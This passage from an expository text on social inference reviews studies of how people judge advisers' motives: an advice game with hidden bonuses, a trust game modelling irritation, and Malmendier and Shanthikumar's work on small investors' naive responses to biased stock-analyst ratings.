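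None of the 12 models includes the adviser's bonuses. In them, "intentions" means a changing tendency to give accurate advice, so the comparison shows how players tracked reliability but not whether they had a theory about why it changed. A player who had guessed the bonus ranges could have anticipated the switch at 35 points, whereas one who only tracked reliability would have detected it only after some bad advice. A model that included the bonuses would have let the researchers test whether players had such a theory.

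Three other advisers, the only ones to earn the largest bonus, tried to confuse their players from the beginning, and their advice was right only 56% of the time. Their players gave the advice little weight, an average of 0.19 on a scale where 0 means using only the chart and 1 only the advice. The fitted model suggests that the one player described in detail thought his adviser's intentions were increasingly changeable, although the adviser's aim never changed. Like the client who reads a steady bias as extra variance, $s^2+b^2$, he was sensible to rely less on the adviser even though his explanation was wrong.

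In a control task with no motive to infer, a blindfolded adviser drew cards from six decks, each of which was right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players knew that the decks differed and could see which one each card came from. They could have predicted 80% of trials correctly by tracking each deck separately, following the good ones and doing the opposite of the bad ones. They managed 64%, about what they would have scored using the chart alone. So people can fail to use systematic errors in advice even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

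*Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* (2026) uses a later version of this task, with recorded advice. It separates changes in an adviser's strategy, such as a shift from mostly honest to mostly misleading advice, from noise within a strategy, such as being honest 60% rather than 80% of the time. This describes reliability in more detail but still leaves out why an adviser would mislead.

### Giving up on a partner

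People sometimes respond to a partner's bad behaviour by withdrawing. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, analysed data from 93 pairs who played a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor gets 20 units and sends some to a trustee. The amount sent triples, and the trustee decides how much to return. All the investors were healthy, and 55 of the trustees had borderline personality disorder, which often involves sudden breakdowns of trust.

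In an earlier model, each player learns how guilty the other feels about taking more than a fair share. This model couldn't explain why some investors abruptly stopped investing. For example, one investor sent nothing after each of two poor returns, but the model predicted these responses in only 11% and 13.5% of simulated runs.

Hula and colleagues therefore added irritation to the model. When a partner's action is worse than expected, the player becomes more likely to act in an irritated state. An irritated player feels no guilt, doesn't plan ahead and ignores everything learned about the partner. Better-than-expected actions reduce the irritation. With this and the other changes, the predicted chances of the two stoppages rose to 43% and 53%.

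For investors, adding risk aversion to the model improved its fit more than adding irritation did. A risk-averse investor may value money in hand more than money the trustee might return. The typical probability the model gave to an investor's actual choice rose from 27% to 38% with risk aversion, then to 43% when irritation was added, compared with 20% for guessing. What looks like a reaction to a bad partner may therefore often be caution that the investor had from the start.

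Researchers' models can also omit a person's true motive. In earlier work, investors paired with patients seemed to differ from other investors in how far ahead they planned. After the researchers added new motives to the model, that difference was no longer significant. They had also changed the range of planning depths, so the new motives may not be the only reason.

Irritation resembles the policy that Alon and colleagues gave their receiver, which was to refuse every offer, but irritation doesn't need an anomaly test. One disappointing return can irritate a player in the trust game, even if the player's model of the partner allowed for it. Because disappointment alone would produce the same behaviour, the data don't show that people detect a faulty model.

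The study comes closest to identifying a missing hypothesis in people with the trustees. Each trustee has a prior about whether the investor might be irritable, and one possible setting, called "ignorant", puts the probability at only 0.1%. The study's approximate learning rule changes this belief so slowly that it would still be below 10% after ten rounds, whatever the investor did. In simulations, a trustee who allowed for irritation noticed a drop in investment and won the investor back with a generous return. An ignorant trustee missed the warning, and investment stayed low.

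The ignorant setting was more common among trustees with borderline personality disorder than among the other trustees ($p = 0.03$, before correcting for multiple comparisons). But ten choices give little evidence about a trustee's prior, and a trustee who recognised the irritation but didn't know how to respond might make much the same choices.

People consider some motives that standard models leave out. *A Computational Model of Non-optimal Suspiciousness in the Minnesota Trust Game* found that a model with only envy and guilt couldn't explain how people's trust varied with the chance of spite. The researchers had to add players' suspicion that a partner might enjoy their losses, and this was the part of the model most closely related to suspicious behaviour. They developed the model with one large group of students and tested it on another.

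### Small and large investors

Stock analysts have incentives like the commission adviser's. They rate shares from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and buy ratings bring their firms more trading business and keep them on good terms with the companies they cover. The incentive to give buy ratings is stronger for *affiliated* analysts, whose firms also earn fees for helping the company sell its shares or bonds. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) studied how investors on the New York Stock Exchange responded to these ratings in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*

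The working-paper version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004), covers about 121,000 recommendations made between 1993 and 2002. Fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". The researchers treated trades under \$20,000 as coming mostly from individuals and trades over \$50,000 as coming mostly from institutions. They measured whether each group bought or sold unusually heavily when a recommendation came out.

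| Rating from an unaffiliated analyst | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy |
| Buy | No reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sell | Sell |

Large traders acted as if each positive or neutral rating were one step too high, and they discounted positive ratings further when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders took the ratings literally and treated positive ratings from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike. Over a year, a portfolio that followed the recommendations literally did about 4.5% worse than expected with unaffiliated analysts and 17.8% worse with affiliated ones.

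Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but that wouldn't explain why they took "hold" literally. Even an investor who had never heard of underwriting could have noticed that analysts almost never said "sell" and concluded that "hold" was close to the bottom of the scale. Small traders could also have avoided affiliated analysts easily, because 105 of the 382 brokerage firms never underwrote shares in the sample. Buying on those firms' positive ratings and holding for a year performed only 0.2% worse than expected. Yet small traders reacted somewhat less to these ratings than to others, though the difference was only marginally significant.

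The small traders' behavior is a poor match for the Bayesian client whose model omits the adviser's true motive but who gradually learns to rely less on a biased adviser. Small traders responded about twice as strongly as large traders to "strong buy" and about ten times as strongly to "buy". Poor feedback may explain some of this. If one share's yearly return typically differs from the market's by 40 percentage points, an investor would need about 300 independent year-long investments to clearly distinguish a 4.5% shortfall from chance. For a 17.8% shortfall, the investor would need only about 20 investments, but would have to keep separate records for affiliated analysts.

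Small traders may also have been responding to publicity more than to the advice. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2007) found that small traders were net buyers after analysts revised their recommendations, whatever the type of revision, and lost money on average. People who buy even after a downgrade aren't following the analyst's advice. But small traders in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data bought slightly more often than they sold on an average day, so part of this buying may have nothing to do with the revisions.

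When more analysts covered a share, affiliated analysts' ratings were further above the average, so wider coverage did not remove the bias. The effect of competition is hard to isolate, because widely covered shares differ from others in many ways.

The analysts might have been too optimistic about companies their firms had chosen to work with. In separate work, Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared analysts' recommendations with the same analysts' forecasts. Affiliated analysts gave more favourable recommendations than others but less favourable forecasts. Someone who sincerely overrated a company would presumably be optimistic in both, so the difference points to incentives. A client could look for a similar mismatch in an adviser's statements without knowing what the adviser earns.

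Small traders changed how they responded to analysts' ratings after a series of scandals. Press coverage of analysts' conflicts of interest surged in August 2001, when an investor's lawsuit over biased recommendations ended in a settlement. Another case revealed that Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, had privately called shares "crap" while recommending them in public. From May 2002, small traders began to sell after "hold" ratings and to buy after "buy" ratings from firms that never underwrote shares.

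Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude that knowing about a conflict of interest is not enough, because information about the conflicts was available before the scandals. But many small investors may never have seen that information, so the scandals may have given them a hypothesis they had lacked. Others may have known about the conflicts but underestimated their effect until they read Blodget's messages. The trading records can't separate these two groups because they are anonymous and don't show what anyone believed. A survey before August 2001 could have separated them by asking small investors whether analysts' employers earned fees from the companies the analysts rated, and how much they thought this raised the ratings.
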